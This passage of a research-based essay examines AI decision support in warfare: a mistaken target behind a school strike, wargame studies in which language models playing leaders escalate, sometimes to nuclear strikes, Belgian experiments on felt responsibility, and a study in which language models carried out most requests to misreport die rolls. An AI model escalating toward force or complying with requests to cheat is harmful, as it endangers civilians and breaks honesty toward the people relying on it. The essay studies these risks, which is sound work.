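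The stronger reason to think the team would have helped is that its search for civilians would not have depended on the targeting database. A targeting officer opens a file on a Guard facility and asks how to destroy it, whereas someone mapping the civilians of Minab would begin with the town and look up its schools. This school appeared on public maps and in business listings.

Opponents of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders slower to adapt an operation. The Minab strike counts against the first argument because the target passed through the existing procedures, though less so if Central Command left some of them out. It is unclear whether anyone asked intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg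 that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill targeting jobs. Restoring the civilian-harm teams would not by itself supply the analysts who keep the main database current.

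### The same target with more time

If an analyst needed two hours to compare old and new images of a site and search public sources for it, checking 1,000 targets would have taken 2,000 hours, or four days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. If only 300 targets were fixed sites with old records, the same analysts could have checked those in little more than a day. These figures are invented, but unless the real ones were many times larger, there was time for the check. Commanders could also have struck the mobile launchers at once and delayed strikes on the doubtful buildings. Some equipment and people would have left the naval base in the meantime, but that would have been a smaller loss than letting a launcher escape.

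More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check what the building was. The entry stayed wrong for about seven years after the analyst's note, and for most of that time the military faced no opening-day deadline. Perhaps nobody had a reason to return to the entry until the site came up for attack, and by then there was no time. A rule against approving any fixed target whose identity had not been checked in the past year, for instance, would have required a new check however fast the rest of the process ran.

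A short delay could have saved most of the children even if nobody had discovered the mistake in the database. Iran closed its schools half an hour before the missiles arrived, and parents were already on their way. A day later the building would probably have been empty, and the damage report might have recorded the destruction of a Guard facility.

### The inquiries and the new checking tool

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would investigate. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command has held them since. Cohen also reports that by early July the military had not ordered the usual last stage of its damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and attributed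 the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It held that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence. Its report is not legally binding. The State Department gave the report no credibility and said that the administration had withdrawn from the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, because it considers the council biased.

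CNN's account of the bypassed alerts may matter more for individual responsibility than anything about Maven. According to Lawfare, people whose failure to protect civilians was reckless enough may be guilty of a war crime. An officer who approved the strike after seeing a warning that the intelligence was years old knew of a risk that an analyst who saw no warning did not. A court would need to know who saw which alerts, and Central Command has restricted access to the interviews that might show this.

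Palantir has meanwhile added a kind of check to Maven that some personnel believed they already had. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or estimate what it misses.

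The new check can identify a school only if it has access to a source that does. In 2026 that meant the analyst's unconnected note, a current satellite image or an ordinary online map. If the check uses only the targeting database, it can show that an entry is old but not that the entry is wrong. If the check proves reliable, staff may also search less themselves.

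## Wargames on whether drones and AI advice make force more likely

Much of the evidence on how readily leaders start or escalate the use of force (the resort threshold) comes from wargames. In these games, military teams retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Language models playing national leaders often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes. Neither result shows how a human leader would respond to an AI system's advice, the most important question for decision support.

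### The argument from cheaper force

A leader who weighs gains against losses will use force when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Suppose a president values a successful strike at 100 points, gives it a 40 per cent chance of success and expects to lose 50 points by carrying it out. The expected gain is 40, so the president does not strike. Striking becomes worthwhile if a drone replaces the pilots and the expected loss falls to 30. It also becomes worthwhile if the expected loss stays at 50 but advice from a planning tool raises the president's estimate of the chance of success to 60 per cent.

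Remote weapons cause the first change, even without AI advice. Software that finds a target does not protect the crew that flies there to bomb it. AI advice causes the second change, and whether that is harmful depends on whether the advice is right. If the true chance is still 40 per cent, the tool has caused an attack that the president would have rejected with accurate information. But a better tool might lower an overconfident estimate from 60 to 40 per cent and prevent an attack.

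The argument also assumes that faster planning leaves less time before a war for diplomacy to succeed or allies to object. The United States had only days to approve its opening targets in Iran in 2026, whereas Palantir says that planning for a similar number took six months before the 2003 Iraq war. Software may therefore have made so large an attack possible at short notice, but without it the president might have ordered a smaller attack instead of waiting.

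The premise about remote weapons has the most support. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research which found that US presidents, security officials and the American public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft.

### A drone or a crew of four

Lin-Greenberg studied what happens after an enemy shoots down a drone rather than a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey downed a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey downed a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Those incidents may have differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames that varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

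The 28 players, who were officers, enlisted personnel and civilians with military experience, formed seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia has shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

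All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, shows of force or flights further from the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. These teams still worried that ignoring the loss would invite attacks on crewed aircraft.

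Seven teams is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain such a clean split. If three teams would have recommended strikes whichever version they read, random assignment would have given the crewed version to exactly those three only one time in 35. A more important weakness is that the crewed version also involved deaths. Lin-Greenberg addressed this in a survey of 158 US military officers, some of whom read that the pilot had been rescued or captured. Even then, officers favoured stronger retaliation than they did for a drone.

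Drones could still increase the total amount of violence. In a 2020 version of the abstract, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make states use force more often while limiting escalation in a crisis. Another wargame suggested that leaders are also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. For example, if a state flies ten crewed missions, loses one in 20, and answers half of its losses with a strike, it will launch 0.25 retaliatory strikes on average. If it instead flies 50 drone missions, loses one in five, and retaliates for only one loss in 20, the average doubles to 0.5, even though each loss is far less likely to lead to a strike.

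MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an account of Lin-Greenberg's later book, describes drones as adding new rungs to the escalation ladder, the strategist Herman Kahn's image of conflict as a series of increasingly severe steps. The 2022 games concern what a side stands to lose by using force. They included no AI adviser, so they don't show how software might affect a leader's judgement.

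### One language model in charge of eight nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a single language model control all eight invented nations in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models, all now obsolete, ten times in each of three starting situations: neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack.

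To measure escalation, they gave every action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. They added up each nation's scores for the day and averaged them across nations. These are the results from the neutral starting situation:

| Model | Average escalation score | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
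|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |

GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through the training that makes commercial models follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons far more often than the others. GPT-3.5's escalation score rose from 10.2 to 26.0 over the simulation, and scores in some runs jumped by more than half in a single turn. All the models built up their armed forces. No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks, but most of the increases were not statistically significant either.

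The score can mislead because it adds together very different actions, so five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear attack. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average score but used nuclear weapons, which GPT-4 never did. A government would probably care more about a rare catastrophic action than about the average.

Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from scholarship that focuses more on how nations escalate than on how they de-escalate, but they did not test this. Some of the invented nations had goals opposed to the existing world order, so even the neutral scenario contained reasons for conflict. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show whether human leaders would have escalated less.

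### Human experts in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared human experts with language models in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams to advise a US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, and the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six, including their discussions, in 80 games. The Lamparth and colleagues paper in the 2024 conference proceedings covers only 107 experts and two models.

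GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the human teams on 16 of 21 possible actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. This count treats every action as equally important, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 is the safest substitute for a human team. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels.

The models were more aggressive than people in some respects but not all. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets, but not to let it fire by itself. After a de-escalatory first move, the human teams' second move was aggressive 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models.

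The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Oddly, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities. Yet describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to any model's choices.

A smaller game had the opposite result. In December 2023, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human council and an AI council each faced the same Taiwan crisis, with the institute's staff playing China. The human council repeatedly escalated, while the AI council played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. One game cannot establish a tendency, but it is a reason to doubt that language models are always more warlike than people.

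### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed these options on a hidden scale, where 450 was the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 was the threat of a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 was full strategic war.

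At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and 16 escalated to strategic threats. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side took nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Only three actions reached the level of full strategic war, and only one of them, by Gemini, was deliberate. The other two came from a rule that occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised launches. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, which was itself extreme but short of full strategic war.

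GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline. In games without one, its escalation typically peaked at 175, the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the typical peak was 900 and it won six of eight. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so differences in their storylines may explain part of the change. Still, a government that tested a model only in exercises without deadlines could overestimate its caution.

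The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The game had no ending in which both sides settled. A concession usually brought a player closer to defeat, so it is less surprising that the models made none. The rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, though, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

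The political scientist John Emery has proposed that highly abstract computer-assisted wargames encourage nuclear use because they hide the moral costs of war from the players. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adopts this explanation in its own design. If he is right, some of the escalation in these simulations comes from the game, and people playing it might escalate too. Payne had no human players to check this against.

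### From a model's choice to a leader's decision

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the results of Rivera and colleagues as a reason for concern about AI that informs military decisions, although the models in that study acted with no human involved. Rivera and colleagues distinguish between a model that advises and one with authority to act. They consider advice the more likely and safer use, but warn that leaders might come to approve recommendations with little thought.

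A leader's decision may differ from a model's choice in a wargame. A model may answer differently when told to play a president under pressure than when an official asks it to compare options. The leader also hears from ministers, generals and allies, and may reject the model's recommendation. The effect on war depends on how often AI advice changes leaders' decisions, and whether it moves them towards or away from force.

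Suppose that, without advice, leaders would use force in 30 crises out of 100, and that a model recommends it in 60, independently of what they think. The model will recommend force in 42 crises where the leader would have held back, and restraint in 12 where the leader would have attacked. If leaders follow this advice half the time in both groups, they use force in 45 crises. If they follow it in one in ten of the first group and eight in ten of the second, they use force in about 25, which is less often than without advice, even though the model recommends force twice as often as they would have chosen it.

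Studies of decisions about single targets give the second pattern some support. Holbrook's participants reversed their answers more readily when the robot's advice was to spare the target, and Israeli personnel were less willing to strike on a machine's information than on a human analyst's. Kahn and colleagues were also interested in how AI might change leaders' decisions about conflict, but their experiment tested the identification of aircraft. Deciding on war takes longer than identifying an aircraft, involves more people and has no answer that anyone can check.

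A direct test could adapt Lin-Greenberg's method. Teams of officials would each write a plan for the same crisis. Two groups of teams would then receive a staff paper recommending either force or restraint, attributed to an AI system in one group and to human analysts in the other. A third group would receive no paper. Because the wording would be identical, any difference between the first two groups would come from the attribution. The test would be expensive because researchers would need about 160 teams in each group they compared to reliably detect a rise in the use of force from 30 to 45 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues assembled 48 teams in all.

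Researchers can study the AI's recommendations on their own more easily. *The Prompt War* (2025) gave a model short descriptions of a possible military intervention that differed only in a few facts, such as whether domestic support was 65 or 25 per cent, and ran each version 100 times. This method can isolate which facts change the model's answer, which is very hard to do in a simulated war with hundreds of moves, but it doesn't measure how a leader would react to that answer.

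### An adviser that argues for restraint

The political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller have said that AI's influence on the decision to go to war is neglected compared with its use on the battlefield. Some researchers who study that decision make a serious case for AI advice. Small groups of leaders are prone to groupthink, in which the wish to agree keeps people from voicing doubts. Senior commanders also rely heavily on intuition, which is fast and often good but can lead them to notice only the evidence that fits their expectations. Unlike a human adviser, a model has no career to risk by objecting. It could set out the strongest case against an attack, look for intelligence that contradicts the preferred plan, or describe how a frightened adversary might interpret a mobilisation. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study diplomacy, argue that AI could help leaders understand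 an opponent's fears in this way.

Other scholars worry that AI will make groupthink worse. If all the officials in a meeting have read the same machine-written assessment, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right, and they may be less willing to challenge it than to challenge a colleague. Officials who rely on such assessments for years may also lose the skill to produce their own.

The wargames offer some evidence on whether models make good dissenters. Lamparth and colleagues' models wrote discussions with a "farcical harmony", in which the simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to replace human debate with a simulation. But the models were asked to imitate a team, not to criticise a plan that people had already written, and newer models wrote better discussions.

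Payne's games are more encouraging about the quality of the models' warnings, though not about their actions. In one game, Claude's written reasoning described a spiral in which each side mistakes the other's defensive preparations for a coming attack, and Claude then de-escalated. In another, it described a similar spiral but then chose a large nuclear campaign. Although Claude failed as a player in the second game, as an adviser it would have given a human leader an accurate warning in time to act on it.

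The warning would help only a leader who wanted to hear it. Officials decide what to ask a model and which answers to pass on, and the simulations show that its recommendations can change with the wording. Staff who wanted war could ask for the case in favour and leave out the case against. They could also tell the model that the chance to attack was about to disappear, much as some of Payne's scenarios did. To make that harder, a government could have a separate team question the model and require that the model's strongest objections reach the leader unedited, with the intelligence behind them.

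## Whether machine recommendations depersonalise killing

Depersonalisation can mean treating the people attacked as data, which is a moral objection. It can also mean weakening the attackers' sense of having chosen to kill, which researchers can test. In two Belgian experiments, cadets and officers felt less responsible for simulated strikes when a machine helped them, but neither experiment showed that they attacked more often.

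### Killing as a system

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz argue that moral restraint erodes when armed forces organise killing around classification, calculation and efficiency. That paper is about autonomous weapons, but in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) they applied the argument to AI targeting in Gaza, where a person still approved the strikes.

They accept that armies need organisation and that the laws of war are themselves fixed rules, but they see danger when eliminating the members of a category becomes the overriding aim. In Vietnam, for example, the US military under defence secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. This encouraged units to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and ordinary Vietnamese clothing could be enough to make someone a suspect.

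Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how people come to take part in such killing. In 1973, Kelman described three processes that weaken inhibitions against violence. Authorisation lets people leave the moral decision to an authority that has approved the violence. Routinisation divides the killing into repeated tasks, so people concentrate on doing each task correctly and have fewer occasions to ask whether the killing is right. Dehumanisation puts the victims outside the group to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought it could also affect the perpetrators, who stop acting on their own judgement.

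Software could contribute to all three. In the fictional case of Christo, the army had approved the cut-off of seven, the analyst's confirmation was a three-minute task, and Christo appeared as a phone number with a score. Renic and Schwarz add that users of any rank can defer to software because it seems neutral and superior.

Their history shows that orderly, unemotional killing can be atrocious. It is weaker evidence that the system itself destroys restraint, because they chose cases that ended badly and in which leaders already wanted to kill or remove large numbers of people. Systems can also protect people. A no-strike list classifies buildings as mechanically as a target list does, and it can protect a hospital even when the crew hates everyone inside.

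### Selection by profile

The dignity objection concerns how an armed force selects its victims, regardless of the consequences. Renic and Schwarz quote the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who wrote that people attacked by an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, because they face a machine. A bomb does the same damage whoever chose the target, so Renic and Schwarz argue that the wrong lies in how the target is chosen. Software may mark a man as a target because his data resemble other people's, and that resemblance may have little to do with what he has done or intends to do. He does not know which facts count against him and cannot contest them.

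Part of the objection to machine recommendations is a worry about mistakes, which better data would reduce. The more distinctive claim is that profiling wrongs even a man it identifies correctly. But the law lets an army attack a fighter because he belongs to an opposing armed group, whatever he has done personally. A soldier who shoots a man because of his uniform also knows nothing else about him.

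A defender of the objection could reply that a uniform is a public sign, whereas a profile is inferred from calls and journeys, and nobody told Christo that these would count as evidence. But when a fighter wears no uniform, his enemy has to infer who he is, and the question is then how carefully someone made the inference. Renic and Schwarz themselves consider the problem especially serious in counterterrorism and urban warfare, where identifying a target takes more than recognising a uniform.

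### Whether human approval is enough

With decision support, a person does the killing and could still show mercy. According to the philosopher Robert Sparrow in *Robots and respect*, the claim that autonomous weapons disrespect their targets is strongest if the robot itself is the killer. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, the claim depends on conventions about what respect requires. When an officer approves a strike, the machine is only a means, so the objection is weaker, though conventions can still matter morally, as customs about treating the dead do.

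Human approval can also be a formality. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give people three roles: preventing harm when a weapon fails, being accountable for its use, and exercising moral agency. The Israeli officer B., who described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, could have been held accountable but had little opportunity for moral judgement. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) calls such approval "nominal input".

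The dignity objection therefore applies to only some of the strikes that people approve. An inquiry could establish which ones by asking what evidence the officer saw, how long the officer had to decide, and whether the officer could realistically have refused.

### Human analysts with phone records

Renic and Schwarz's own evidence shows that people also depersonalise targets without AI, so the objection is not specific to it. They quote an American intelligence source on the special operations forces that hunted people with armed drones, with no machine recommending whom to kill. The source said that to an analyst the person was "just a 'selector'", and that staff eventually stopped using the target's name.

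If it is wrong to kill Christo on the basis of a software score of his call records, it is hard to see why it would be right if an analyst had reached the same conclusion from the same records by the same rules. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by an autonomous weapon should be morally different from being killed by a human combatant. Skerker and his co-authors also ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons differ from the objections to long-distance weapons guided by people.

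The remaining differences between software and analysts working by hand are differences of degree. An analyst might notice something the scoring rules leave out, such as the fact that most of Christo's calls went to his brother. Software can also score a whole population, as Lavender reportedly did, while analysts working by hand usually need some reason to open a file. But an analyst with a checklist and a daily quota may notice no more than the software, and an analyst with time to investigate may use a score as one clue among many. The objection is most convincing as a demand that someone consider the individual, and an army can meet or fail to meet that demand with either method.

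In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller asks whether critics reject any comparison between people and machines or only doubt that machines would do better. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic call a side-by-side comparison unproductive, though Heller finds them ambivalent.

The answer matters if the two aims conflict. Suppose a process that relies on software kills 10 civilians in 100 strikes, while one in which analysts consider each person individually kills 15. No experiment can settle the disagreement between people who give dignity absolute priority, and so must accept the five extra deaths, and people who count only deaths, and so must accept that an army may kill people whom nobody has considered as individuals.

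### The interface as a moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2006) argues that the interface of a system that can harm people may become a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets users detach themselves ethically from what they do. A screen can keep the victim remote, and users can treat the computer as another member of the group and pass some of the responsibility to it.

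Cummings's evidence is mainly about remoteness. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to a learner. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the learner and 35 per cent when the learner was out of sight. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports virtually no refusals to fire from long range. These findings do not show what a machine's recommendation adds, because a bomber crew could be just as far from its victims without any computer advice, and Milgram's participants took instructions from a person.

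*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a motive for using such a buffer. People who rely on their own judgement and get it wrong may find guilt hard to avoid, whereas those who deferred to a machine can share the blame with whoever decided to use it. An officer might then follow a recommendation without believing that the machine was more accurate. Software labels made no measurable difference to cadets' decisions in the Australian experiment, and the paper recommends next testing whether people shift blame to the software when they understand that a mistake could be fatal.

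Leaders may have the same motive. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns that confidence scores and validation procedures could serve as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own act.

### Felt responsibility among Belgian cadets

Two experiments at Belgium's Royal Military Academy measured how responsible people felt when a machine helped them. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 cadets to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack an enemy on a radar-like grid. The enemy would kill five allies if they held fire, but attacking might kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. The machine either gave them a basic display, added a scale showing the risk to allies, or recommended whether to attack.

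Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers in scenarios that put civilians and infrastructure at risk. Participants reviewed each scenario with or without an AI recommendation and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide.

| Average felt responsibility, from −100 to 100 | 2023 | 2025 |
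|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 84 | 75 |
| Scale showing the risk | 72 | Not tested |
| Recommendation | 59 | 69 |
| Effect size (partial eta squared) | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Partial eta squared is the share of variation in the ratings associated with the machine's help, after excluding other sources such as stable differences between people. Both values are large by convention, but a small shift can produce a high value if most participants share it. The 2025 shift was only six points on a 200-point scale. Even with AI advice, participants rated themselves much closer to fully responsible than to the midpoint.

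The timing of the question may partly explain the larger drop in 2023. The 2023 cadets gave one rating after each block of 45 decisions, which may have led them to think about how they and the machine had shared the work. The 2025 participants gave a rating after every decision, just after seeing its outcome.

In 2023, the risk scale alone lowered people's sense of responsibility by 12 points, although it made no recommendation. Adding a recommendation lowered it further, but not by a statistically significant amount. If the result holds in practice, software that only describes a situation could also weaken users' sense of responsibility.

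The 2023 experiment also included a less direct measure, based on people's tendency to judge the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they acted voluntarily. The cadets estimated the delay between their final key press and a tone, and the machine's help did not significantly change their estimates. They may still have felt that they caused the result, even though they assigned the machine some of the responsibility when asked.

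### Responsibility and the decision to attack

The share of attacks in the 2023 experiment did not change significantly with the machine's help, but the design could hardly have revealed an increase, because the machine recommended whichever choice was expected to kill fewer allies. With 20 allies at a 20 per cent risk, for example, an attack would kill four on average, while five would die if the cadet held fire, so the machine recommended attacking. At a 30 per cent risk, an attack would kill six, so it recommended holding fire.

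The cadets faced 15 combinations of numbers and risks in the difficult cases. By this rule, attacking was better in seven, holding fire was better in seven, and one was a tie. The cadets attacked in 54 per cent of these cases on average, so even if they had always followed the machine, the total number of attacks would have been almost unchanged. A machine that recommended attacks more often might have had a different effect.

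With recommendations, the cadets chose the option with the lowest expected losses 95.8 per cent of the time across all cases, compared with 92.6 per cent with the risk scale. They felt less responsible but did not choose worse by this standard. Their lower ratings of responsibility may have been accurate, since the machine had done part of the work. In 2025, Salatino and colleagues reported that the type of scenario affected how often participants attacked, but they reported no such effect from AI advice.

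The shorter time limit also lowered felt responsibility in the 2025 experiment, from 73 to 71. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so a colleague's recommendation might have reduced felt responsibility as much as the machine's did. Holbrook and colleagues found that people defer to a machine even when its advice is random, but people who defer can still feel that the decision was their own.

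A weaker sense of responsibility would be dangerous if it made people less careful. Cummings describes a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which some participants in a simulated flight task had to justify their strategies and results. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. This is indirect evidence that accountability affects how carefully people check automation. It suggests that an army should make analysts explain their approvals, not just remind them that the final decision is theirs.

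### Delegation and dishonesty outside war

Evidence from outside war suggests how an interface might make wrongdoing easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. Nobody else saw the rolls. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

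Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. When they had to specify what it should report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. The share fell to about 50 per cent when they chose example data to train the machine, and to 15 per cent when they set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them get a dishonest result without specifying a false report. The first study had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave similar results.

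Vague instructions may have mattered more than the involvement of a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people. Of the four language models, all now old, three complied with 98 per cent of requests for full cheating and the fourth with 79 per cent. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned money for complying.

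*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people could involve an AI when deciding how much money to give someone else. Those who involved it gave less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to use it, as one would expect if they wanted a moral buffer. But participants chose whether to involve the AI, so some of those who did may already have intended to give less.

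A commander who demands more targets can likewise leave the method unstated, and staff can meet the demand by lowering a cut-off without naming anyone. The comparison is limited because lying for a few cents is very different from killing, and because the machines in Köbis's experiments carried out the task instead of advising on it. The finding about refusals may be more relevant, because a person compiling a target list by hand, unlike a classifier, can object to including someone.

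### Anger, guilt and distance

Defenders of military AI reply that human emotion is a cause of atrocities. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes a summary of the roboticist Ron Arkin's view that machines would not seek revenge or become angry or scared. Article 36, which wants some autonomous weapons banned, disputes the use of this argument to oppose regulation.

People also commit atrocities at close range. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an official Australian inquiry that found credible evidence linking 25 military personnel to the unlawful killing of 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. They also describe the British marine Alexander Blackman, who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Blackman depersonalised his victim without a machine-generated score, and he knew that the killing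 was wrong.

Renic and Schwarz accept that passion causes atrocities but reply that "cold violence" causes others. They also cite research attributing close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to human misidentification. Those casualties may result from neither passion nor cold violence, so accurate identification may matter more than the attackers' feelings.

Arkin's argument also applies less well to decision support, because angry people still make some of the decisions. Israeli officers described a mood of revenge among those using Lavender. Software may stop a grieving soldier from picking names, but an angry commander can still lower the cut-off for selecting targets or accept more civilian deaths.

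Physical distance does not always bring emotional distance. Drone crews may watch a person for long periods before a strike, and Renic and Schwarz acknowledge many accounts of the intimacy and psychological strain this involves. They conclude that dehumanisation in the US drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers, not crews. They also mention Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a relatively minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima, then suffered immense guilt and became a psychiatric patient.

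These accounts show that remoteness does not always protect people from guilt, but they do not show how often drone crews suffer psychological injury. They are also limited evidence about an analyst who only confirms scores, because a drone crew may see the target's daily life and the aftermath of the strike, while the analyst may see neither.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from taking part in something they believe is wrong. Cummings fears much the same effect. Less guilt would be a benefit after a careful, lawful strike, but the prospect of guilt might stop someone from approving a careless one.

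Detachment can also make restraint easier, since an analyst in a distant office can usually wait without personal danger. A centrally organised process also gives leaders a way to restrict killing, even when it has made killing easier. Barack Obama said the machinery of the drone programme had started "becoming too easy" and that he had to impose substantial reforms.

### Testing the people who select targets

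The Belgian experiments measured responsibility among cadets and officers playing drone operators, not among staff who use targeting software in war. The field study *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) compared machine with human advice among 62 US cadets, who worked with a humanoid robot or a human adviser for three months. It found that cadets who had changed their position after one recommendation often changed back when the adviser urged them to put civilians first. The cadets justified their choices by citing duties of protection as well as trust in their adviser. However, the study used moral dilemmas and did not ask cadets to approve people for attack.

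*The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* offers a useful model for measuring responsibility. Participants either chose freely whether to give someone a painful shock or followed orders from an officer or a civilian. The researchers collected responsibility ratings and estimates of the delay after each action.

A targeting experiment could give experienced analysts the same nominations, attributed to software in half the cases and to a colleague in the other half. Half the files in each group would show a name, a photograph and family details, and the rest would show only a number and a score. Researchers would record how responsible the analysts felt, how long they examined the evidence, and how many wrongly nominated civilians they approved as targets.

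This experiment would separate the effect of machine advice from the effect of seeing a person as data. If analysts approved more civilians as targets when the file lacked a name and a face, whether a person or a machine had nominated them, the army should change the file even if it kept the software. If analysts felt less responsible but checked just as carefully, the moral buffer would exist but would not have worsened their decisions in the experiment.

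A single session could not show how relying on the software affects people over a career. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn of "moral deskilling", in which people who repeatedly leave moral decisions to software lose the ability to make them. To test this, an armed force would have to follow its analysts for months or years and periodically give them difficult cases without the software.

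## The proposal to regulate decision support like autonomous weapons

If staff approve a machine's recommendations with hardly any checking, their strikes may involve little more human judgement than an autonomous weapon's attacks. Some legal scholars and policy researchers therefore want limits on both technologies. The comparison holds for some uses of targeting software and makes a good case for restricting them, but it does not justify placing every decision support system under the rules for autonomous weapons. The most specific rules and the main treaty talks currently cover only weapons.

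### The argument for comparable limits

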